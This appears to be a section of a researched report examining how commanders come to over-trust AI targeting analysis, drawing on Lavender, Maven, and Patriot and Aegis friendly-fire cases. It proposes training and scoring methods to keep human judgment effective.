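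The military had more than six years to act on the analyst's note, so Minab is a poor example of a decision made in seconds. What officers checked mattered more than how long they took. A minute on the school's website would have given an officer good reason to stop the strike, but an hour spent comparing the database entry with imagery that didn't show the school would have turned up nothing wrong.

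### Lavender

The claim that approvals in Gaza took little time comes from people who say they gave them. Keating relays a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that soldiers in the early days of the war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system designed to identify members of Hamas, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

The +972 report appeared in April 2024 and relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 of them. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm the person was a man. The army itself had calculated the error rate by manually checking a sample of several hundred marked people. The officers said the army then approved wide use of the system's lists.

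At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks for one person. If the 10 percent rate held for the entire list, about 3,700 people on it would not have been members of an armed group. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not a count of deaths, and 20 seconds may not have been the typical review time.

The Israeli army rejected this account. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

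Both sides could be partly right. An army can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. Six officers are too few to establish how common such brief reviews were, and a written rule doesn't prove that anyone followed it. Records of how long the reviews took and how many ended in rejection would be much better evidence.

The officers' account also suggests a cause other than automation bias, namely the army's choice of how high a score had to be for a person to become a target. The officers told +972 that the number of people marked kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold for labelling someone a Hamas operative.

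Suppose an AI system with a strict threshold marks 1,000 people as fighters, and 900 of them are. A commander who wants more targets lowers the threshold, which adds 2,000 people with weaker evidence against them, of whom 1,000 are fighters. The longer list is only 63 percent accurate, and the number of people wrongly marked has risen from 100 to 1,100. If reviewers caught half of these errors, they would still pass 550, more than five times as many as were on the shorter list before any review. In this invented example, the commander's choice of threshold does far more harm than any bias among the reviewers.

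If +972's sources are right, the first link failed because a list with one error in ten was unfit to be the main basis for killing people, though it might have been useful for deciding whom to investigate. The second link didn't fail in the usual way, since the army had measured the error rate and knew the list was imperfect. The third link failed. The pressure was at least partly self-imposed if the anonymous claims about target counts that Amoroso and colleagues cite are true.

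The fourth link failed unusually fast. The officers say that superiors authorised acceptance, so it didn't have to develop through months of unchecked successes. This may also explain why Lavender differs so much from the Israeli experiment in which military personnel often rejected a targeting system's advice, since an officer's private distrust has little effect if her orders are to treat the list as settled.

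More technical knowledge would have done little to help a reviewer with 20 seconds per name, but it could have helped whoever set the threshold. An accuracy of 90 percent measured at one threshold doesn't carry over to a lower one, and a commander who didn't know this might have thought the longer list was as reliable as the sample. A commander who knew it and lowered the threshold anyway would have been accepting more wrongful deaths in exchange for more targets.

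## How does accepting AI analysis become a habit that weakens command?

The officers who described Lavender said their superiors authorised them to accept its lists. In most headquarters, officers would more likely come to accept AI analysis through small steps that seem sensible at the time.

Suppose the eleven trucks really are rocket launchers. The commander approves the strike without checking, and it works. After forty more approvals like it, her staff cuts the review from ten minutes to three. The headquarters above her sees that three minutes is enough and moves half her imagery analysts to another unit. Her operations officer then rewrites the procedure so that targets go straight from the software to her screen, and the remaining analysts stop searching the drone video themselves. A year later, nobody on the staff has built a target list by hand, so nobody can make one when the enemy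 jams the link to the software.

She has the same authority to approve or refuse a strike as on the first night, but she has lost the information, time and competence that appropriate control also requires. No public record documents all of these steps in a single real headquarters. The evidence covers each step separately, and some of it is weak.

### What a run of successes proves

A run of good results is strong evidence only if somebody would have noticed the bad ones. Compare a good tool that is wrong 1 percent of the time with a poor one that is wrong 5 percent of the time. If the staff checks every finding, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 findings is

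0.99^100 ≈ 0.37 for the good tool and 0.95^100 ≈ 0.006 for the poor one.

A clean record therefore favours the good tool by about 62 to 1. Suppose instead that the staff checks nothing and hears about only one wrong finding in ten, perhaps because a patrol happens to reach the site. The chance of a clean record is then 0.999^100 ≈ 0.90 for the good tool and 0.995^100 ≈ 0.61 for the worse one, so a clean record favours the good tool by only about 1.5 to 1. The commander sees 100 apparent successes in both cases, but in the second she has learned very little about the tool.

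Armed forces also learn from investigations. A War on the Rocks article on oversight cites the 2021 review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul, which reconstructed what the analysts saw and assumed. The article warns that such learning stops if an AI system nominates targets in a way nobody can trace. An investigation also cannot correct the habit in time if nobody discovers the mistake.

### Is this "normalization of deviance"?

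The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, although the design allowed for no such damage. Each time, they analysed the damage, concluded that enough safety margin remained, and recorded the risk as acceptable. The next safe flight seemed to confirm their judgment, and damage that had once been a warning became an expected result. Vaughan's main finding was that managers and engineers had mostly followed NASA's rules but had gradually changed what they counted as normal.

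Much of this applies to a headquarters. The habit can form without anyone being reckless. Each acceptance makes the next one easier, and a busy schedule discourages anyone from reopening a settled question. Vaughan also found that information about the danger weakened as it moved through the organisation, much as "probably a launcher" becomes "a launcher" on the way to the commander.

The main difference is that NASA recovered its boosters, so its engineers saw the damage to the seals and explained it away. A staff that never checks its targets doesn't know its own error rate, and might behave quite differently if it did. The case of the Chinese ship would be closer to Vaughan's pattern if, as CNN's sources said, similar errors had happened before and the people who knew about them let the practice continue.

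The Minab strike partly fits this pattern. The military had tolerated an outdated target database for years, but that had little to do with AI, and CNN's sources blamed the bypassed warnings on a rush at the start of the war. Lavender fits the pattern least. If superiors measured an error rate of 10 percent and approved the lists anyway, they openly changed the standard, and their officers weren't deviating from it.

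### Faster reviews and smaller staffs

Adm. Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign in Iran, said AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the 1,000 targets struck on the first day as ten times what was possible before Maven. If the same number of staff handle ten times as many targets, they have a tenth of the time for each.

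That doesn't have to mean less judgment. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes targeting without Maven as a manual process, full of inefficiencies and chances for error, in which soldiers collect data, seek permission and match weapons to targets. If software saves an hour of this work, officers could still spend ten minutes checking whether the target is what it seems. Cooper's figures don't separate time saved on clerical work from time cut from judgment.

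Probasco's paper reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps used 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 targeting cell, which had 2,000. The corps did this in its Scarlet Dragon exercises, which range from simulations to live fire at practice targets, and the paper relies largely on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors involved in the project. An exercise can show that a small cell is fast, but not how it would cope with a month of casualties, jamming and deception. The larger cell may also have caught mistakes because more people saw each target. If only one in twenty of its members ever questioned a finding, that was 100 people, five times the size of the new cell.

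Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If a cell of 20 people made them all, it would have 72 seconds of combined staff time for each decision (20 people × 3,600 seconds / 1,000 decisions).

There is little evidence that AI has already caused staff cuts. Probasco describes what a small cell can do but doesn't identify posts that the Army has abolished, and press accounts attribute the loss of the Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists to Hegseth's cuts. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, however, explicitly argues that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and spare the experienced officers who can challenge it. A smaller headquarters is easier to move and to hide from drones. But officers gain that experience partly by producing information. A colonel can spot a weak estimate because she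 wrote many estimates as a captain, so an army that automates the captain's work will need another way to train its colonels.

### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that rewards speed. Hegseth tells commanders in it that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", though he doesn't define "imperfect alignment". He wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of public release. He also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and listed testing and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove obstacles. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

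Several of the orders bear on habit. Staffs must redesign their procedures as if today's AI had existed when they first wrote them. Seven priority projects must report every month on how fast they deploy and how long their operations take. One of these projects develops AI agents for everything from campaign planning to strikes. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. An officer who spends ten minutes showing that a target is false slows the operation, and these measures give her no credit for the check unless the department counts avoided mistakes as an effect on the mission.

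Exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a funding review. A commander could satisfy this rule by starting an exercise with AI and switching it off halfway, which would be excellent practice at working without it, but leaving it on throughout also satisfies the rule, is easier, and results in higher usage figures.

The strategy also includes some protection against dependence, calling for feedback from operators within days and for designs that let the military replace one component without rebuilding the rest. Hegseth's argument that a slow military may lose to a fast one is also serious. The document is evidence of what the Pentagon rewards, but not of how officers have responded.

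### What happens to unpractised skills

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. The best measurement of it comes from medicine. Doctors at four Polish centres began using AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

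According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterward. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

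The doctors weren't beginners, and the drop appeared within three months. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the season may have affected detection. An adjusted analysis still found lower odds of detection after AI was introduced (an odds ratio of 0.69), though it could adjust only for differences the researchers had recorded. The review found no other study with direct evidence of this effect. A Norwegian trial report, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, also describes the evidence on whether these aids improve or erode skill as scarce.

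An analyst who searches drone video does something similar to these doctors, so the result is a reasonable warning for imagery cells. It is much weaker evidence for the erosion that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat expect in command intuition, which Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly. Dobos and colleagues describe a related fear, "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who leave ethical decisions to software lose the ability to make them. Neither argument is backed by measurements of a decline. The Australian trainees whom Dobos and colleagues tested mostly relied on their own eyes, though a single session can't show what years of use would do.

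Losing a skill doesn't always matter. If an AI aid finds more adenomas than the doctor misses through lost skill, patients are better off as long as the aid works. Military systems, however, face an enemy who is trying to stop them from working.

### Giving up Claude

On 27 February 2026, after a contract dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, which unintentionally tested the department's dependence on a single tool.

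Many Pentagon users didn't want to give up Claude. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Military Times, describes staff who delayed switching because they were still building automated tasks with Claude, and developers who would lose the agents they had made to sift large amounts of data. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because it contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Joe Saunders, the head of one contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

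The change took just over seven months, about five weeks more than Hegseth had allowed. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, and a spokesperson confirmed this in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites several sources who said the military was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that the work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago". The military may have kept using Claude longest outside Maven, but the published accounts don't make this clear.

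The users' reluctance is weak evidence of over-trust, because preferring a better tool can be a sign of good judgment. Several of them thought Claude was the best tool, and one contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The episode does show how deeply a model can become embedded in an organisation in less than two years. Lauren Kahn of CSET told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play".

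It also shows that the Pentagon had alternatives if it had time to switch. Other companies had models ready, and the staff who returned to Excel still knew how to use it. An enemy who cuts a headquarters off from its software won't give six months' notice, so a better test would be whether the staff could plan the next day's operations without that software. *The Machine Staff* warns that a headquarters may perform very well in a connected exercise and be helpless when the network fails.

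Michael now regards reliance on a single model as a mistake, and the Pentagon uses several. Using several protects the Pentagon if one supplier leaves, but it protects less well against shared errors, since models from different companies often give the same wrong answer.

### How one leader's choice spreads

Subordinates learn what a leader wants by noticing what she questions. One defence official told Vincent that staff may not bring a product into the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once. The official sensibly wanted people to learn the tool. The rule requires staff to use AI, not to believe it, and a product might well improve when a model points out a gap. But if every product has passed through the same model, the official can no longer compare any of them with one that hasn't. A leader who kept the rule but also asked what the staff had rejected, and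 why, would set a different example.

The way blame is assigned also sets precedents. Petrov later told the BBC's Russian Service that nobody would have criticised him if he had passed the false missile alarm up the chain of command. An officer who sees that accepting a false alert goes unpunished, while rejecting a true one ends careers, may follow the system's alerts without trusting them.

The commander who cut her reviews to three minutes had worked with longer ones and could return to them. Her successor inherits fewer analysts, a written procedure and a daily target count that assumes three-minute reviews. If the successor asks for ten minutes, she will look slow, and she may not have the people to use the extra time.

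The habit can also affect allies. The BBC reports that some allies use Maven to share intelligence with the United States. An allied headquarters that receives a finding through Maven may not know how carefully the Americans reviewed it. If it repeats the finding in its own report, readers may again mistake one source for two.

Hegseth describes military AI as a race, and each side can cite the other's progress as a reason to review AI analysis less. But a rival's adoption of AI is poor evidence that it works. According to *The Machine Staff*, Chinese procurement documents present decision-support systems partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses among Chinese officers. An army with strong officers would have less to gain from these systems.

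A shared model can also produce something like groupthink, the tendency of a group to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. Ordinary groupthink needs pressure, such as a general who dislikes dissent. With a shared model, five officers can each ask the same question in private, get similar answers, and arrive at the meeting already in agreement, without anyone having suppressed a doubt. The commander then has reason to feel reassured, even though all five opinions came from the same model. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call the wider problem "algorithmic monoculture" and fear that forces that rely on similar systems will miss the same surprises. Nobody has yet shown this happening in a military staff.

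### Telling control from formal approval

A commander's signature shows that she had the authority to approve a strike. To judge whether she had appropriate control, an observer can start with how often the headquarters rejects the system's findings, how long it spends reviewing them, and what share it checks against evidence from outside the system.

A low rejection rate may mean that nobody is checking the findings or that the system is very good. A higher rate isn't necessarily better. For example, suppose two headquarters each review 500 findings, and a later audit establishes which were wrong.

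| | Headquarters A | Headquarters B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong findings | 50 | 50 |
| Findings rejected | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong findings among those rejected | 5 | 40 |
| Wrong findings accepted | 45 | 10 |

Headquarters A and headquarters B both reject 10 percent of the AI's findings. Headquarters A rejects right and wrong findings at the same rate, so it does no better than rejecting them at random, while headquarters B rejects four out of five wrong findings. The rejection rate means little until someone establishes which findings were wrong.

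An average review time would not show how long officers spend on the hardest cases, as with the targets in Iran, so a better sign is whether they spend longer on those than on the easy ones. The share of findings checked can mislead if staff count a second look at the same screen as a check. The share should include only independent verification, and it should be highest where a mistake would kill the most people.

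Changes in how often the staff rejects the AI's analysis are even more revealing. When a headquarters moves to new terrain or receives a new model, rejections should normally rise until the staff has learned how the system now performs. If the rejection rate stays flat while accuracy falls, the staff is approving the analysis out of habit.

A headquarters has to measure its own acceptance rates because those found elsewhere differ too much to substitute for them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time even when these were wrong, but the West Point cadets switched to wrong advice only about one time in twelve. Public accounts of Maven give none of these figures, and the only one for Lavender is one officer's recollection of 20 seconds per target.

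### What practice teaches, and what delay costs

Repeated use can also improve judgment. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon project noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to fix it, according to Probasco. People who had used Claude for months learned by trial and error which answers to double-check, Scientific American reports. Kahn told the magazine that she worries about a slightly higher risk of automation bias just after a change of model, and the article notes that users will be looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes new ones. If the Pentagon brings in each new model within 30 days of release, what officers learn about one model's mistakes may often become outdated soon after they learn it.

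Experience with software helps users judge it only when they find out that they were wrong. The soldiers could see the weather and the algorithm's poor results at the same time. A commander whose strikes nobody investigates may use the same software for years and become more confident without becoming a better judge of it.

Slow decisions also kill people. While a staff checks a launcher, it may fire. Counting lives alone, a check is worth the delay if

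*p* × *c* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *q* × *k*

where *p* is the chance that the finding is wrong, *c* is the chance that the check would reveal this, and *m* is the number of people a mistaken strike would kill. On the other side, *q* is the chance that a real launcher fires because of the delay, and *k* is the number of people it would then kill.

Suppose that *p* is 10 percent, *c* is 80 percent, *m* is 12 and *k* is 3. If *q* is 20 percent, the check saves 0.96 lives on average and loses 0.54, so it is worthwhile. If *q* is 50 percent, the check loses 1.35 lives, and fewer people die on average if the commander skips it. She can't decide by arithmetic alone, because the law still requires her to verify the target. But the calculation shows why one habit can't suit every case. A building can't move, so when a planned strike on one can wait, *q* is close to zero and almost any check that might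 expose a mistake is worth the time.

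## What training prepares leaders to question AI analysis?

A commander who has practised deciding whether a check is worth the delay will make that decision better. Air defence crews have faced similar choices since the 1980s, using automated systems that classify objects on a screen, with little time to question the classification. Their equipment is much simpler than a language model, but the findings of several official inquiries into its failures are public.

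### How Patriot crews learned to trust the system

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, fires only after an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system meant for the first salvo of a nuclear war, when commanders would have tolerated mistaken shots. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes that Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War made the Army complacent. The Army then cut crews' training and assigned less experienced people to them.

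During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units engaged 11 objects that the system had classified as missiles. Nine were missiles, and the other two were the British Tornado and the American F/A-18 mentioned earlier.

The Patriot system mistook the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the British board of inquiry counted firing doctrine and crew training among the contributing factors. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised recognising generic threats more than spotting false alarms. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had held fire while its flight path changed. The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds.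 Better training could have helped the crew use a minute to watch the track a little longer, but even a sceptical crew could have done very little in ten seconds.

Training was only part of the problem. A British defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Tornado's identification transponder had failed, and the battery had no proper link to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, argues that the crew would have been more likely to override the system if it had known the Tornado was flying with a second aircraft whose transponder worked. US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

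Before the F/A-18 shootdown, commanders had added a check by keeping the launchers on standby, so that Patriot couldn't fire until someone had taken a second look. Radar interference then made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready". Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit the F/A-18. The officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot. A general course on automation might not have helped him, because he needed to know what his order would set off. A commander whose approval makes Maven send fire orders to the artillery likewise needs to know what that approval will set off.

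Later reviews agreed that the training had been too narrow. The Army's inquiry, which Hawley quotes, criticised an emphasis on "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had atrophied. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That trust suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. The board wanted operators to have more control and, in a passage Hawley quotes, recommended that they practise on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

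### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

The Navy's Aegis air defence system can automate almost everything that the Army's Patriot can. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET study (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), compares how the two services prepared people to use these systems. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be malfunctioning.

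The Navy's approach didn't prevent a far deadlier mistake. In July 1988, the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down the Iranian airliner mentioned earlier, killing nearly 300 people. By CSET's account, Aegis correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The crew had strong reasons to expect an attack. Their ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier. The study cites research that attributes the mistake to the design of the displays and to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief.

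The CSET study concludes that people who have learned to be sceptical of a system can still misread it under stress. This is plausible, but the *Vincennes* shootdown is weaker evidence for it than the study suggests. The training manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the crew had learned. The claim that Aegis worked correctly rests on a 2018 article in the naval magazine *Proceedings*. The comparison between the services covers only a few accidents, and Patriot crews in Iraq were mainly defending against ballistic missiles, which leave less time for human judgment.

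The manual shows how distrust can go wrong. It tells sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if they can't get a valid identification signal and have no time to send aircraft to look, so a sailor who doubts the equipment may be more likely to shoot. Distrust can also leave a force undefended. Hawley warns that a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who don't let Patriot work automatically.

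### What armed forces teach now

West Point made "The Human and the Machine" its academic theme for 2024–25, according to Defense One. The academy wants cadets to have "justified confidence", its term for calibrated trust. The cadets in the experiment described earlier took their test at the end of that year, but the results don't show how much the year's teaching contributed.

The Pentagon's 2020 AI education strategy covers the wider force and divides it into six groups, including people who lead AI work, build the software or only use it. The training combines open online courses, live small-group sessions, virtual classrooms and a project at work. A division commander belongs to at least two of the groups, because she decides how her headquarters uses AI and acts on the results.

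Different jobs call for different training formats. The Pentagon's many new chatbot users need simple habits above all, such as opening every document that a chatbot cites. An online lesson can explain this to a million people cheaply. A general rarely opens the documents herself, so she needs to practise with the people who do. Staff and war colleges already bring such people together for planning exercises, so they are a natural place for this practice.

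Britain was teaching officials to question intelligence before chatbots became common. After the official inquiry into the Iraq war criticised flawed intelligence and groupthink, the defence ministry published a handbook, *The Good Operation*, in 2018. It explains how to make a "reasonable challenge" to a plan and recommends seeking outside opinions and using red teams, independent groups that attack a plan's assumptions. An officer can use the same methods on an AI analysis without knowing how the model works.

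The British defence laboratory Dstl has also commissioned short stories about future threats. In one, commanders too eager to experiment with AI break the rules of war. Fiction may make the danger easier to remember, but its readers expect something to go wrong, unlike an officer giving her fortieth routine approval.

Japan's Ministry of Defense issued its first AI policy in July 2024, describing AI as an aid to human judgment. Japan's air force has also stressed the need for AI literacy education. Like the American strategy, these documents show what a force intends to teach. Someone would have to test the students to find out what they learned.

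Ministers who decide whether to go to war have even less time for courses than generals. In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute, working for British intelligence organisations, recommended short expert briefings immediately before major security decisions that depend heavily on AI-enriched intelligence. This timing helps because ministers wouldn't have to remember a course from years before. But the briefings would be optional, and the leaders who most need them may be the least likely to ask for them.

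### A syllabus for a commander

A commander without a technical background could cover the essentials in two days and then practise for an hour or two every few months. The course might look like this:

| Subject | Time | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 2 hours | Work out how many alerts are false when real targets are rare |
| Data limits | 3 hours | Trace a summary back to the original reports and find what it lost |
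| Questions for the staff | 3 hours | Question an analyst who answers only what the commander asks |
| Planted errors | 1 day | Accept, reject or check findings against the clock |

Patriot's record in Iraq would make a good lesson on base rates. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriot units shot down two of them, or about one in 20,000. Yet Iraq fired so few missiles that those two aircraft made up 18 percent of the American engagements. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and Patriot units had made the same two mistakes, only about 2 percent of the engagements would have been wrong. Many of the 41,000 flights probably never came near a Patriot battery, but this doesn't affect the 18 percent.

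For the lesson on data limits, the instructor could hand out the page about the eleven trucks with the original video and messages. The commander would have to find the duplicate message and mark every claim the page states with more certainty than its sources support. She could then look at the same road on a map that shows which areas no sensor had covered.

The third lesson is about getting information from people. An analyst may know that an image is a week old and not mention it because nobody has asked. A commander could practise questions such as these:

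- What is the oldest piece of evidence here, and would the finding survive without it?
- Who has seen the original report?
- Have the software, the terrain or the enemy's behaviour changed since anyone last tested this?
- What did the software rank just below the findings on this page?
- What will happen automatically if I approve?
- Who set the deadline, and what could we find out before it?

The F/A-18 case shows why a commander should ask about automatic actions, and asking about the ranking can expose an error of omission. She can't ask everything in two minutes, so the instructor should make her choose one question and explain why.

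### Practice with planted errors

Trainers could adapt the Defense Science Board's "unbriefed surprises" for AI analysis. They would take old findings whose truth they know and alter some of them. They might replace a recent photograph with an old one, enter one report twice, or move a detection to terrain where nobody has tested the software. They should also delete a real rocket unit from some of the lists to test for errors of omission.

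Training exercises should include some correct findings that look suspicious. Otherwise officers will learn to reject anything unusual, which would be disastrous if the enemy did something unusual. Trainers also shouldn't announce how many errors there are, and some sessions should contain none. If a fifth of the findings are false in every exercise, officers will come to expect that rate and may be unprepared for a system that makes one error in 200.

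The hardest errors to catch come after a long quiet period. Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the Patriot shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." A realistic exercise should therefore include some errors that appear only after hours of correct findings. The time limits should also vary, so that a commander learns which checks fit into the time she has. With two minutes, she can ask one question. With ten, she can send someone to find the original message, and with thirty she may be able to get another drone pass.

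Officers should learn the right answer soon after each decision, because feedback combined with payment made people more careful in Shaw and Nave's experiment. Trainers must also keep the altered findings on a separate copy of the system, since a fake launcher that reached the live database could get someone killed.

The Army has already shown that this kind of training needn't be expensive or secret. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a desktop course for new Patriot officers and their assistants. Its unclassified scenarios are set in the southeastern United States and present the kinds of problems that expert crews said had forced them to make difficult decisions. After trying it, soldiers reported significant improvement in six of 11 areas, but they were rating their own skills, so the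 result doesn't show that they would make better decisions in combat. A course that raises confidence more than ability could make over-trust worse.

Short exercises can also mislead the trainers. An officer who normally catches half of all errors has a 19 percent chance of catching at least four out of five in an exercise and looking like an expert. Trainers need results from several sessions before they can judge her skill.

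### How should trainers score the decisions?

Suppose officers each review 100 AI recommendations over several sessions, and 80 are right. Officer A accepts 78 of the right recommendations and 15 of the wrong ones. Officer B accepts 50 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. The trainers add 10 points to an officer's score for each wrong recommendation she accepts and 1 point for each right one she rejects, so a lower score is better.

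Officer A: (15 × 10) + (2 × 1) = 152

Officer B: (4 × 10) + (30 × 1) = 70

An officer who ignored the system and rejected everything would lose 80 points. Officer A does much worse than that, and officer B does slightly better. If the trainers had counted only correct decisions, officer A would have won by 83 to 66.

The ranking depends on the costs:

| Cost of a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection | Officer A | Officer B | Reject everything | Accept everything |
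|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 152 | 70 | 80 | 200 |
| 1 and 1 | 17 | 34 | 80 | 20 |
| 20 and 1 | 302 | 110 | 80 | 400 |
| 1 and 10 | 35 | 304 | 800 | 20 |

Compared with officer A, officer B accepts 11 fewer wrong recommendations but rejects 28 more right ones. She therefore scores better only if a wrong acceptance is counted as more than about 2.5 times as harmful as a wrong rejection (28 / 11). If it is counted as more than 12.5 times as harmful, rejecting every recommendation scores better still. The high ratios might suit a planned strike on a building in a town, where the commander can wait. The last row might suit a base under missile attack, where firing an interceptor at nothing does far less harm than letting a missile through. Commanders and lawyers should agree on the ratio for each kind of decision before the exercise, because otherwise which officers look competent will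 depend on the ratios the trainers choose.

Officer B's better score in the first row doesn't mean that she is better at spotting errors. Psychologists use a measure called *d′* (d-prime) to separate that skill from caution:

*d′* = *z*(share of right recommendations accepted) − *z*(share of wrong recommendations accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Officer A accepts 97.5 percent of the right recommendations and 75 percent of the wrong ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.29. Officer B accepts 62.5 percent and 20 percent, which gives about 1.16. They can tell right recommendations from wrong ones about equally well, but officer B wants more evidence before she accepts one.

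A frightening lecture about AI might therefore lower officer A's score from 152 to about 70 without making her better at judging evidence. Trainers should look for an officer who accepts more of the right recommendations without accepting more of the wrong ones. If officer B learned to accept 70 right recommendations and still only 4 wrong ones, her score would improve to 50 and her *d′* would rise to about 2.

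The exercise should also let officers ask for a recommendation to be checked. If each check took 0.2 points off an officer's score and always gave the right answer, checking all 100 recommendations would take off only 20 points. An officer who had time for these checks and made none would deserve a poor score, even if she guessed well.

### Does the training last?

The best evidence on whether such lessons last comes from Patriot, and it is discouraging. After the shootdowns, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added similar incidents to its courses, and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that training didn't get much longer and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

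The problems soon reappeared in testing. In 2005 and 2006, Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for a trial of new Patriot software that the Army had designed partly to prevent further shootdowns. Hawley writes that the unit completed its training events without reaching the required performance. Attendance records alone would not have revealed this shortfall. During the trial, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often.

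The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, similarly found that training didn't prepare operators for complex engagements in a later trial, which ended in January 2013. Two earlier trials had shown the same problem. The Army had also moved many of the unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy. A headquarters can similarly lose what it has learned when its trained officers leave.

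DOT&E's finding matters because Hawley had been warning about Patriot's automation since 1992 and might be inclined to see his fears confirmed. But the office judged readiness for complex engagements in general and didn't measure over-trust separately. A lack of further shootdowns wouldn't prove the training had worked either, because the Air Force took over the authority to approve Patriot shots after the F/A-18 was lost and still held it in 2017.

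Applying the training to new situations seems to be the hardest part. Hawley found that mistakes like those of 2003 were most common when a test departed from its script and crews met something they hadn't trained for. A commander who has practised finding duplicate messages may still miss an old photograph. To find out whether she has learned a general skill, trainers would have to test her months later on a kind of error the course never included.

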